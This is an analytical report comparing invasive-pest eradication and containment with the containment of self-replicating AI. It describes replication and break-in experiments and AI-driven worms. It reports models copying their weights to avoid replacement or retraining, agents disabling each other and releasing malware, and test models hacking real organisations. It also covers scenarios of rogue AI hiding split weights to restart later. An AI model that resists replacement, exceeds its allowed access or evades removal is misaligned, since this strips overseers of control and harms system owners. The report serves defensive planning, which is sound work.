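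Whether they were trying to eradicate the emerald ash borer or contain it, crews needed to find young colonies and couldn't. A colony had usually been breeding for years before anyone noticed it, so almost every one found on either side of the boundary was a breach that had already enlarged the infestation.

That explains why officials could not stop the beetle, but it is weaker evidence that they could not slow it. APHIS judged the quarantine a failure, although nobody measured how fast the beetle would have spread without it. A quarantine also has an advantage over searching because inspectors can stop untreated firewood without knowing whether it contains larvae.

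New queens flying in from outside are the main obstacle to both containing and eradicating fire ants. A barrier against them would have to be at least 12 miles wide, and crews would have to bait it indefinitely. The American quarantine avoids that expense but does not stop mating flights.

### The screwworm barrier in Panama

Stopping a pest's spread at a fixed line can make sense where its range narrows. The best test of this is the New World screwworm (*Cochliomyia hominivorax*), a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. An infested animal may die within two weeks without treatment.

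The fly's weakness is that females usually mate only once. Factories breed the flies in huge numbers and sterilise them with radiation, and aircraft release them. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that do not hatch. If sterile males greatly outnumber wild ones for long enough, the population dies out.

The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026) describes how the United States used this method to push the fly south. Officials declared the country free of the fly in 1966, except for Texas, which they declared free in 1982. After a widespread outbreak in 1972, the United States and Mexico set up a joint commission to move the barrier into Mexico, and later campaigns cleared Central America. By 2006, a factory in Panama was supplying flies for a permanent barrier in the Darién Gap, near the Colombian border. The releases had to continue indefinitely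 because the fly remained common in South America.

From 2012 the US agriculture department spent about $20 million a year on the barrier, which paid for 20 million sterile flies a week and the field work. In 2025 the department estimated that its investment saved American cattle producers $2.3 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2025). Even a tenth of that saving would be more than ten times the cost.

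In 2022 inspectors confirmed 621 cases in the barrier zone, the most since 2006. The factory raised output to 24 million sterile flies a week, but in January 2023 the screwworm began spreading beyond the zone, and Panama recorded more than 6,500 cases that year. The screwworm reached southern Mexico by November 2024. On 3 June 2026 the agriculture department confirmed it in a calf in Zavala County, Texas, roughly 3,300 kilometres from the Darién. It had spread at nearly 1,000 kilometres a year, about fifty times the speed assumed for an unmanaged spongy moth front.

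No government has publicly explained why the barrier failed. The number of cattle in the Darién had more than doubled since 2006, to about 133,000, which gave the fly more animals to infest. The agriculture department also pointed to poor wound care by farmers and problems with the supplies used to rear sterile flies. Some researchers suspect that decades of breeding in captivity had made the sterile males worse at competing for mates. The budget had stayed at about $20 million a year while prices rose.

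The outbreak is still growing. The department had confirmed 45 American cases by 10 August. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) put the total at 116 in early November, almost 55 per cent more than a week earlier. The department classed 60 of those cases as inactive, which means the animal needs no further measures, but the fly may still be breeding nearby. By mid-November there were 139 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, and officials were restricting animal movements in all or part of 31 Texas counties, according to *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026). On 29 November, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported that a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response.

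That shortage follows from losing the narrowest line, at the Darién. Twenty million flies a week had been enough there in most years, but the department thinks an eradication campaign may need hundreds of millions. In August, USDA APHIS listed a factory in Panama producing about 100 million a week and a newly converted one in Mexico working up to the same output. A Texas factory designed for 300 million a week was still under construction.

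Between October 2023 and May 2026, the department committed about $1 billion in emergency money, as much as the barrier would have cost over fifty years. Of that, $726 million is for the Texas factory, which will be useful for a long time. The remaining $273 million would have paid for the barrier for more than thirteen years. These sums exclude ranchers' losses and the lost trade in Mexican cattle, which the United States suspended for most of the period from November 2024 to August 2026. A 1976 outbreak cost the Texas economy an estimated $1.8 billion in 2024 dollars.

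A stronger barrier would probably have been worth buying. If a breach costs $1 billion, spending another $20 million a year pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points. The barrier lasted about 17 years, which suggests a yearly risk of around 6 per cent, though a single failure is weak evidence for any rate. Nobody knows whether more money would have prevented the breach.

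Sterile flies first eradicated screwworm and then kept it from returning, so the case supports the view that containment and eradication succeed under the same conditions. Containment also depended on being able to eradicate any screwworm that got past the barrier. When screwworm turned up among deer in the Florida Keys in 2016, officials eliminated it by March 2017 for about $3.2 million. From 2023 the fly spread faster than the factory in Panama could supply sterile flies to contain it.

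### Partial success

The screwworm barrier was meant to stop the fly completely. Supporters of containment can reply that slowing an invader is a more forgiving goal, though Fletcher and colleagues deliberately left slowing out of their definition of containment. *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species* makes the usual argument that once a species is established, removing every individual is often practically impossible, but managers may still be able to delay its arrival elsewhere.

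A programme that aims only to slow a pest can miss colonies every year and still have some effect, because each colony destroyed delays the spread even if others survive. Slow the Spread has delayed the spongy moth despite several bad years. Managers still have to find enough colonies to slow the pest, which crews could not do with the ash borer.

An eradication campaign has to kill nearly every individual. Suppose crews kill 99.9 per cent of a pest and the survivors double in number every year. The population returns to its old size in ten years, and if the survivors are scattered across the old range, they don't have to spread far to reoccupy it. The public has then paid for permanent removal and received several years of reduced damage. A campaign against spongy moths has some margin for error, because moths in sparse colonies often fail to find mates. Fire ants leave less margin, because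 a queen has already mated when she lands and can restart the infestation alone.

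## How replicating AI spreads and how it can be removed

Like a fire ant queen, one surviving copy of a replicating AI could restart the population. It would need a computer to run on and a way to reach other computers. How people could cut it off depends on what the AI copies.

### What a copy needs to survive

A model that copies its own weights doesn't depend on the company that trained it. It still needs a computer with enough memory to hold the weights and enough processing power to run them, usually one with a graphics processor (GPU). It could hack into such a computer or rent one. Renting takes money and an account with a cloud company, which can close the account. If a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

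An agent could instead copy only its instructions and stored memory, and pay a company to use a model. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the first such agents will rely on the leading commercial models. Their files would be small enough to run on almost any computer, so these agents could spread much more easily than weights. But every copy would depend on a few companies. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a provider shuts down a model's server, copied agents that use it stop too. The provider would first have to distinguish the agents from its ordinary customers, and the agents might open new accounts or switch to a model they can run themselves.

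A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. An AI-driven worm uses a model to work out how to break into each machine. It can install the model on powerful computers and have weaker devices send queries to them.

| Replicator | What the copies need | Who can cut them off | What may be left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies its weights | Computers that can run the model; money if it rents them | Cloud companies and the owners of hacked machines | Copies on machines nobody checks; stored weights |
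| Agent that rents a model | An account, money and almost any computer | Model providers and payment companies | Text files that could run with another provider |
| AI-driven worm | Machines it can break into, some able to run a model | Owners who repair or disconnect their machines | Copies on neglected devices |

These categories can overlap. A worm that carries its own model needs much the same hardware as a model that copies its weights, and is just as hard to switch off centrally. The main difference is that a person designed the worm to spread.

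### Tests of copying

RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into separate tasks, such as passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, but later models have done much better in tests of the whole process.

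Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tried the copying step from start to finish. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they told agents built on two open models to replicate themselves on the machine they were running on. A trial succeeded if the agent left a separate, working copy, which one agent did in five of ten trials and the other in nine. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the program running its own model.

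The team's 2025 study covered 32 systems, 11 of which replicated. Success rose with size, from 10 per cent of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. The researchers gave every system access to the target computer, so the results show that models could install copies of themselves on a computer but not that they could break into one. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, another LessWrong post, argues that the agents in the 2024 study fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation set by METR, a research group that tests AI systems.

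### Tests that include breaking in

In a May 2026 study from Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, Air and colleagues also tested whether agents could break into a machine. The agents had to find a weakness in a test web server, take control of the machine and install a working model there. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent.

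That rise shows how quickly models improved at the task, but neither Claude model copied itself. Outsiders have no access to Claude's weights, so the agents installed the weights of Qwen3.5, an open model made by Alibaba. The highest success rate for a model copying its own weights was 33 per cent, achieved by a smaller Qwen model running on a single GPU. Excluding refusals also raises some of the rates considerably. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of the runs in which it cooperated, but in 7 per cent of all runs. Refusals matter less if someone releases a model deliberately, because the researchers could often get round them by describing the task differently.

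A population grows only if copies make further copies. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Each machine had a different weakness. The larger model's success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first copy to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. The targets differed, however, so the later copies may not have been any worse at replicating.

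The researchers made all these break-ins easy. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and it held the login details the agent needed. The agent also already knew each server's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication on the open internet is probably finding poorly protected computers with suitable GPUs.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI-driven worm spreads through a whole network. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines resembling a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. The worm used an open model small enough to run on one GPU, inside a program that guided the model through each stage of an attack.

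On average, the worm took full control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them. It found the planted weakness in 82 per cent of attempts but gained control in only 44 per cent, mostly because the model made mistakes in its code. Once it had control, it installed a copy 88 per cent of the time. The spread was resilient because when one copy failed, another could try again.

Every machine in the test network had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had active defences. A real company's network would slow the worm more. In the main experiment, the copies also shared a fixed pool of GPUs instead of running the model on the machines they captured. When the team separately tested running the model on captured machines, the worm set up a working model and a new copy in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. The shared pool makes the measured speed hard to interpret. It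 saved the time needed to install models, but it may also explain why the number of infected machines rose in a straight line at first instead of doubling repeatedly.

### Replication on cheap devices

If replicating AI needed expensive GPUs, officials could concentrate on the relatively few places that have them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest that it may not need them for long. The two Anthropic researchers asked a model with 9 billion parameters to set up nine types of hardware, and it got another model running on eight. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, could complete the whole process in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2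 by the end of 2026.

量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the research, reports that GLM-5.2 tried to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight machines on an isolated network. Copies reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. Copies could pass on notes about problems they had solved, which raised the success rate for installing a model from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. Later generations might therefore spread better without any change to their weights. The tests left out some security steps, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, so the rates would be lower against protected devices.

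The researchers also split a model with 26 billion parameters among fifteen Android television boxes costing $55 each. People, rather than an AI, set this up. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If breaking into a machine took 300 questions to the model, with 500 tokens in each answer, the attack would take about four and a half days at that speed. This fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a population might take days to double.

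A population of slow AI copies could still be large. Kimwolf, a network of hacked devices, had more than two million at its peak, mostly television boxes and cheap routers. In groups of fifteen, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model. 量子位 reports that these copies could together produce 80,000 tokens a second, roughly as many as 40 top-end GPUs, although the measured speed implies about 52,000 tokens a second. Either way, a small data centre could do more work, but shutting down the copies would mean reaching millions of devices in people's homes.

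Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that Palisade's results posed an immediate threat. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention, and the most powerful models need too much hardware to spread this way. These are good reasons to expect the first replicators to be small. But the objections are much weaker for a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 16 gigabytes at standard precision and about 4 when compressed. Transfers are also less likely to be noticed on home networks, which are rarely monitored.

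### Outside the laboratory

No self-sustaining population of replicating AI is known to exist outside a laboratory as of early December 2026. One could have gone unnoticed, however, because a small population on television boxes could be mistaken for an ordinary network of hacked devices. People made the same kind of mistake with the emerald ash borer for years.

AI agents have broken into real organisations' systems, though. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had done this to three organisations during testing, days after OpenAI reported a similar case (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Neither company reported that its models had copied themselves onto the systems they entered. A model in such a test normally runs on its developer's computers, so it stops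 when the developer ends the run.

A different experiment came closer to replication. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had given three Claude agents conflicting versions of the same programming job without telling them about one another. Over four hours the agents disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and released self-replicating malware. The model did not copy itself, but stopping the agents would not necessarily have removed the malware.

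These cases also do not show whether a model would try to replicate without instructions. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy their weights after learning that their developers planned to replace or retrain them, but note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. The immediate risk is therefore easier to establish for a worm that someone releases on purpose, since its designer can give it the goal of replicating.

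### How ordinary worms spread and persist

Computer worms can spread far faster than any insect. In July 2001, Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. In January 2003, Slammer infected about nine-tenths of the vulnerable computers online within ten minutes. Slammer fitted into a 404-byte message, while the largest model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times as much.

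Doubling times make the difference easier to see. A population that starts with one copy needs 20 doublings to reach about a million. The table uses a steady doubling time, although real worms slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines. The figure for Palisade's small Qwen model is based on every copy making one attempt an hour and a third of attempts succeeding.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Time to reach about a million |
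|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes | 12 hours |
| Small Qwen model, as in Palisade's tests | 2.4 hours | 2 days |
| AI on cheap devices, doubling every three days | 3 days | 2 months |

The Qwen figure is close to a worst case, because there may not be a million vulnerable computers with suitable GPUs. Guan's AI-driven worm took about five days to reach half of a network of only 33 machines. Ordinary worms can be faster because they repeat a fixed attack, while Guan's needed hundreds of answers from its model for each target. Guan and colleagues expect the difference in speed to shrink as models and hardware improve.

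Because an ordinary worm's attack is fixed, defenders can also stop it by repairing the weakness it exploits. They often do this too late. Months before WannaCry struck in 2017, Microsoft had released a repair for the weakness the worm used, but WannaCry still infected hundreds of thousands of computers. An AI-driven worm could try another weakness when someone repairs the first. In the Toronto tests, the worm also read public information about weaknesses disclosed after its model's training had ended, and used them to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

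Self-replicating software takes much longer to remove than to spread. The Conficker worm began spreading in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Each day, the infected machines checked a new list of web addresses for instructions, so a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's operators could use them. The operators lost control and eventually abandoned the worm. Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected. Most owners had little reason to remove the worm because it no longer did much they would notice.

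If every provider cut off an agent that rents its model, the agent could end up like Conficker, with harmless files left on many computers. A model that runs on its own weights needs no orders from outside, so blocking its communications would stop copies from cooperating, but each could still work alone.

An infection can also return after it has been removed. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malware. In April an update from the police deleted the Emotet malware from the infected machines. By November criminals were rebuilding the network, using computers infected with another program. The police had removed most of the population, but some of the people who could start it again were still free. Anyone who keeps an open model's weights and the program built around them could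 likewise restart a replicating AI after it had been removed.

### Who could remove the copies

Model providers could act fastest against agents that rent a model, because they can suspend accounts, withdraw access and look for the same behaviour across many customers. They have no such control over published weights. Websites that host open models could remove the files, but this would only slow new copies. In Palisade's tests, some agents downloaded weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, but most successful copies did not depend on that site.

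Cloud companies can shut down rented machines and search for others that behave the same way. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning as possible signs of a replicating agent. But companies that work with AI move large models and run them on GPUs every day, so the search could produce many false alarms. The search would also have to be quick, because each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. Organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a security industry report that Air and colleagues cite.

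Network operators can block traffic and disconnect infected customers, but they usually cannot delete anything from a customer's device. Device makers can send software fixes if their products still accept them, but cheap television boxes often get none. Companies can divide their networks so that an infected machine reaches only a few others, and they can check permission for every connection. Guan and colleagues recommend both measures, which contain an infection without anyone having to find every copy.

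Governments can seize servers, order companies to act, and sometimes get a court's permission to delete malware from private computers. They need other governments' help to do these things abroad. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* crisis exercise, establishing who was responsible for the AI agents' attack was central to planning an international response. If officials wrongly blamed another country, they might lose its help in finding the copies there.

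Even a coordinated clean-up would have to keep copies from returning. Guan and colleagues argue that their worm has no single point of failure because surviving copies can take over the work and reinfect cleaned machines. But their claim that the worm would keep working after any subset of infected machines was disabled is too strong. If defenders shut down every computer that could run the model, copies on weaker devices would have no model to query and could not plan further attacks. Those computers are therefore the best place to start, but only until ordinary household devices can run a capable model together.

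### Last resorts

If a population of replicating AI had already spread too widely for ordinary methods, governments could consider drastic ones. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options for an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat: shutting down the global internet, setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of them is a reliable solution, and each could itself do catastrophic damage.

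Shutting down the internet might involve interfering with the systems that direct traffic between networks. This may be practically impossible because there are so many cables and alternative routes, as 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* explains. A shutdown would also leave copies of the AI running on the machines they already occupied, and they could start spreading again when the connection returned. In the meantime, defenders could not send repairs over the network. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI, and it would be very expensive.

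A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. An American test 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii. Reaching copies of an AI on every continent would take several explosions, and weights stored on shielded equipment could survive. The pulses would also disable power grids, hospitals and the computers needed for the clean-up.

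Releasing an AI to hunt another resembles biological control. The hunter could search more machines than people can, but its makers might be unable to recall it. Someone tried a simple version of this in August 2003 with Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to protect.

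In 2024, METR analysed *rogue replication*, in which AI agents acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale, and thought authorities would struggle to shut down a population spread across many hidden groups of computers. METR was reasoning about what capable agents could do and did not test whether any agent could do it. The agents would have to keep earning money or capturing machines without attracting attention, and keeping access to machines was one of the agents' weakest skills in AISI's 2025 tests. If agents learn to do this, officials will have the best chance of eradicating them while there are few copies and most are on machines that cloud companies control.

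## When to switch from eliminating replicating AI to limiting its range

There appears to be no published estimate of when governments should switch from trying to eliminate a replicating AI to limiting its range. The closest is Crawley and Tanaka's calculation of how large a population of cooperating AI agents must be before it can grow. The invasion models can give a rough answer, but only by analogy. Nobody has yet fought a self-sustaining population of AI copies, so there are no measured costs to put into the formulas, and the worked examples below use invented figures.

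### Three positions

The argument for eliminating every copy is that a single survivor could restart the population. That survivor would probably be one that the first search could not find, and its descendants may get better at breaking into computers or earning money. If they could eventually cause an irreversible disaster, even a very expensive campaign at the start would be worthwhile.

*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, comes close to this position. It warns of a "point of no return" and calls for a nonproliferation treaty. The post is about preventing a release, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with tolerating copies that have escaped. Crawley and Tanaka cite a related warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a coordinated swarm of agents could take over internet infrastructure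 through lasting networks of hacked machines.

Supporters of limiting the range would deny copies the things they need, such as hardware, accounts and access to critical systems. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls for containment first and then elimination. Containment cuts a rogue AI off from data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. This step only has to stop the AI from operating freely, even if the AI survives. Gruetzemacher wants officials to eliminate it before they lift the restrictions, because otherwise the danger returns to roughly its original level. But he also says that leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely would be a sure but extremely costly way to keep the threat down. He doubts that governments would choose this unless the damage had been close to existential.

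The strongest argument for limiting the range is that nobody has to find every copy or control every computer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once a population is loose in open networks, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all of them. But a cloud company can still check who is renting its machines, a bank can refuse to open an account, and a hospital can take its equipment off the internet. Each measure gives some protection even if the others fail.

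The third position is to tolerate harmless replicators and act only on damage. Fisheries managers take a similar approach to the European green crab. *An integrated integral projection model (IPM2)* finds that trapping cannot eradicate the crab where new ones keep arriving. Managers in that situation often aim for "functional eradication", which means keeping its numbers low enough to prevent unacceptable harm. For AI, this would mean ignoring an agent that only earns enough to pay for its own server and pursuing the ones that steal or attack, which would leave investigators more time to protect places like hospitals.

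This position has little support among people who write about rogue AI. One reply to the Alignment Forum post reports that a researcher regretted how much people treated autonomous replication as a threat in its own right, but doubting a threat is different from advising governments to tolerate it. Gruetzemacher uses "nuisance rogue" for an AI that resists shutdown but is too weak to be hard to contain. His framework would not justify shutting down critical infrastructure to stop one, but he would still isolate it.

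Tolerance may also be hard to reverse. In the model in *Protecting endemic species from African Catfish invasion*, control becomes more expensive once local people develop a taste for the invading fish. The manager then slows the growth of the fish population but no longer finds eradication worthwhile. People who make money from replicating agents, or become attached to them, might likewise resist their removal.

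### Translating the terms

| Term | For an insect | For replicating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Land where it lives or could live | Computers open to copies |
| Damage | Yearly loss per infested square kilometre | Yearly loss per copy, or per system reached |
| Barrier cost | Traps and treatment along the front | Repairs, identity checks and disconnections that keep systems closed |
| Clearing cost | Treating infested land | Finding and removing copies, and the disruption to the computers' users |
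| Reinvasion | New arrivals in freight | New releases and restarted copies |

A computer is open if a copy of the AI could get into it and run there. Limiting the range means keeping the number of open computers small, or at least keeping the most important ones closed.

The right way to measure damage depends on what the copies do. If they send spam, each extra copy adds about the same harm, so blocking them from a few systems achieves little unless it also reduces the number of copies. If most of the harm would come from copies reaching the systems of power companies and hospitals, blocking them from those systems prevents most of it, even while copies run elsewhere.

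The barrier-zone model is mainly used to decide how fast to let an invasion's front advance. That decision has no direct equivalent for replicating AI, because geography barely constrains how software spreads. A planner instead has to decide which systems to close to it. The matching rule is to start with the systems where closure prevents the most damage per dollar, and stop when closing the next one would cost more than the damage it prevents.

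A population of AI copies also grows differently. With no front to confine it, it can double repeatedly until open computers become scarce. Until then, a population that starts with N₀ copies and grows at rate r has N₀e^(rt) copies after t days, where r is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in days.

### The largest population a team can clear

Suppose N copies are running and defenders can remove at most K a day. The population gains rN copies a day and loses K, so it shrinks only if

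N < K/r

The table uses an invented team that can remove 1,000 copies a day. The 2.4-hour doubling time comes from the self-replication tests by Air and colleagues, and the three-day one from the estimate for AI on cheap devices.

| Doubling time | Largest population the team can shrink | Time for one copy to multiply to that number |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours | About 140 | 17 hours |
| 1 day | About 1,440 | 10 days |
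| 3 days | About 4,330 | 36 days |
| 7 days | About 10,100 | 93 days |

The last column is the time officials have to notice the population, agree on a response and bring the team to full strength. If the number of copies doubles every day, officials who take two weeks to respond will be too late to eliminate the population.

A larger team gains little time against AI that replicates quickly. Doubling the number of copies the team can remove each day doubles the population it can handle, but the copies reach the new limit after one more doubling time, which is one day for those that double daily. In the earlier example of an insect front advancing at 5 kilometres a year, doubling the crew would have added more than six years. Against software, detecting the population early and preparing a response in advance therefore help much more than hiring extra people afterwards.

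If the population starts below the limit, the time needed to clear it is

t = −(1/r) × ln(1 − rN₀/K)

When the population doubles weekly, the team can clear 5,000 copies in about seven days. If officials wait a week to start, there are 10,000 copies and clearing them takes 47 days. If they wait three more hours, the population is too large for the team to shrink.

These times are optimistic because they assume that the team removes copies just as fast when few are left. *Using remote sensing data within an optimal spatiotemporal model*, a study of an invasive tree in an Italian national park, warns against that assumption, since crews spend longer searching as their targets become rare. In its model, the removal rate rises with the number of targets and then levels off. A simple version for AI copies is KN/(N + H) removals a day, where H is the population at which searching cuts the team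 to half its top speed. The population then shrinks only if

N < K/r − H

If H is 2,000, the limit for weekly doubling falls from about 10,100 copies to 8,100. For daily doubling, the right-hand side is negative, so the team cannot reliably shrink a population of any size. A planner who measured the team's speed only during the first busy days would miss this.

Cooperation between copies could make small populations easier to eliminate. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents search together for a way into new computers, and a larger group is more likely to succeed. The population grows only when κp(N) exceeds μ. p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost during each attempt. In their example, 16 agents have a 10 per cent chance of success but need a 20 per cent chance to replace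 their losses. The population declines unless it starts with more than about 463 agents.

This resembles the spongy moth's trouble finding mates at low density, and it would mean that defenders could leave a few copies and let them die out. But the exact threshold is too sensitive to the assumptions to plan around. If defenders removed copies faster, so that the agents needed a 30 per cent chance of success, the same formula would put the threshold at about 21,000. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and do not claim that real agents are near any such threshold. The published tests they found of agents cooperating on cybersecurity tasks used at most 16 agents, while OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Copies that can replicate without help would have no lower threshold.

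### New releases

According to *Towards the genetic control of invasive species*, pest managers usually attempt eradication only if they can remove the species faster than it reproduces at every density, keep new individuals from arriving, and prevent resistance to their methods. K/r addresses only the first of these conditions.

The second may be harder to meet for software. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, shows that unauthorised copies can accumulate without limit even when every line of descent is dying out, if a growing authorised population keeps producing them. Suppose a company's agents accidentally start 50 unauthorised copies a day, and defenders remove half of the existing ones each week. The number of unauthorised copies then settles at about 500. If the company runs ten times as many agents and the accident rate per agent stays the same, it settles at about 5,000.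 Removing copies faster would lower these numbers, but they would fall to zero only if the accidents stopped.

### Adding the costs

A team may be able to eliminate a population and still have good reason not to. Let E be the cost of an attempt, s its chance of success, and R the present value of removing new releases after a success. Limiting the range costs C a year, the remaining copies do D of damage a year, and the discount rate is a. If the attempt fails, the government pays for E and then has to limit the range anyway. The attempt is worth making if

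E/s + R < (C + D)/a

A 50 per cent chance of failure therefore doubles the effective cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is also roughly what the government would pay if it kept trying until it succeeded, provided each attempt had the same cost and chance of success.

In this invented example, an AI has 5,000 copies, their number doubles weekly, and a team can remove 1,000 a day. Because the copies keep multiplying during the clean-up, the team has to remove about 6,900. Each removal costs $20,000, including the disruption to the computer's owner, for a total of $138 million. If every copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping detection, the chance that none escapes is about 50 per cent. There is a new release every five years, and each one requires another 1,000 removals. Limiting the AI's range costs $10 million a year, and the remaining copies do $15 million of damage a year. The discount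 rate is 5 per cent. The table changes one of these figures at a time.

| Change | Eliminating (E/s + R) | Limiting the range | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $355 million | $500 million | Eliminate |
| Copies double every four days | $820 million | $500 million | Limit the range |
| 2 in 10,000 copies escape detection | $630 million | $500 million | Limit the range |
| Each removal costs $40,000 | $710 million | $500 million | Limit the range |
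| One new release every year | $675 million | $500 million | Limit the range |
| Discount rate of 10 per cent | $315 million | $250 million | Limit the range |
| Remaining damage of $40 million a year | $355 million | $1,000 million | Eliminate |

Faster growth can make containment the better choice even when the team could still remove every copy. If copies double every four days, the team has to remove about 11,600 of them instead of 6,900. That costs more, and more copies have a chance to escape, which lowers the chance of success to 31 per cent. The earlier result that faster spread can favour eradication does not apply here, because the team's capacity is fixed.

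To have an even chance of removing all 6,900 copies, the team can miss no more than about 1 in 10,000. With only 100 copies, it could miss 70 in 10,000 and have the same chance. Elimination is therefore much more plausible in the first days, even for a team with plenty of capacity. This calculation assumes that misses are independent, which is probably not exactly true. If nobody can inspect a certain brand of television box, for example, every copy on those boxes will survive.

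The cost of limiting the range is just as uncertain. Air and colleagues expect containment to become much harder once self-replication works on cheap, widely available hardware, because there would be far more computers to close off. If that raised the yearly cost from $10 million to $30 million, limiting the range would cost $900 million in present value, and even the expensive attempt to eliminate copies that double every four days would be worth making.

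### Copies that hide

Unlike an ash borer larva, an AI could hide on purpose and change its hiding place after watching a search. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI splitting its weights among many people's devices before officials contain it. A small program would then monitor the news and restart the AI when the restrictions ended.

Stored files are a serious problem for eliminating replicating AI because they have no natural lifespan. They are like buried seed that never dies, and in the weed model of Fletcher and colleagues, eradicating a weed with such seed would always cost more than containing it.

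A dormant copy does no damage and does not multiply. Stored copies also gradually disappear as owners replace their phones and wipe their servers, although this can be slow, as it was with the Conficker worm. A planner could therefore declare success after several years without any activity and treat a copy that later becomes active as a new release, which adds to R. This works only if officials keep the ability to respond quickly, and it would fail if many copies became active at once.

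### Controls that favour evasive copies

Partial control can leave behind the copies that are hardest to remove. Cadotte compares this with antibiotics, which can kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to start the next infection. If 100 of 10,000 copies can evade a particular search, a campaign that removes all the others leaves those 100. If they double weekly, the population returns to 10,000 in less than seven weeks, and the same search would find none of them.

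However, selection has little effect among exact copies of the same weights and instructions. It needs differences that pass to the next generation, which could arise if agents rewrite their own instructions or leave notes for their successors. Evasion may also be a disadvantage, since a copy that limits its network traffic to avoid attention will probably spread more slowly. A commenter on the 2024 Alignment Forum post said the broader argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans is fairly weak.

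Where selection is a real danger, it is a stronger reason to avoid light, repeated culling than to avoid elimination. Three unrelated search methods that each miss 1 per cent of copies would together miss one in a million, if their misses were independent. Using them all at once gives a partly evasive copy less chance to survive and improve. Limiting the range also causes selection, because closing ordinary computers to the AI favours copies that can break into well-defended ones.

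### Repairs that close many computers at once

A software company can sometimes patch millions of computers in a few days, while foresters cannot make every oak inedible to caterpillars that quickly. The benefit is often smaller than it first appears, as WannaCry showed, but of all the differences between replicating AI and insects, the speed of patching most favours limiting the range.

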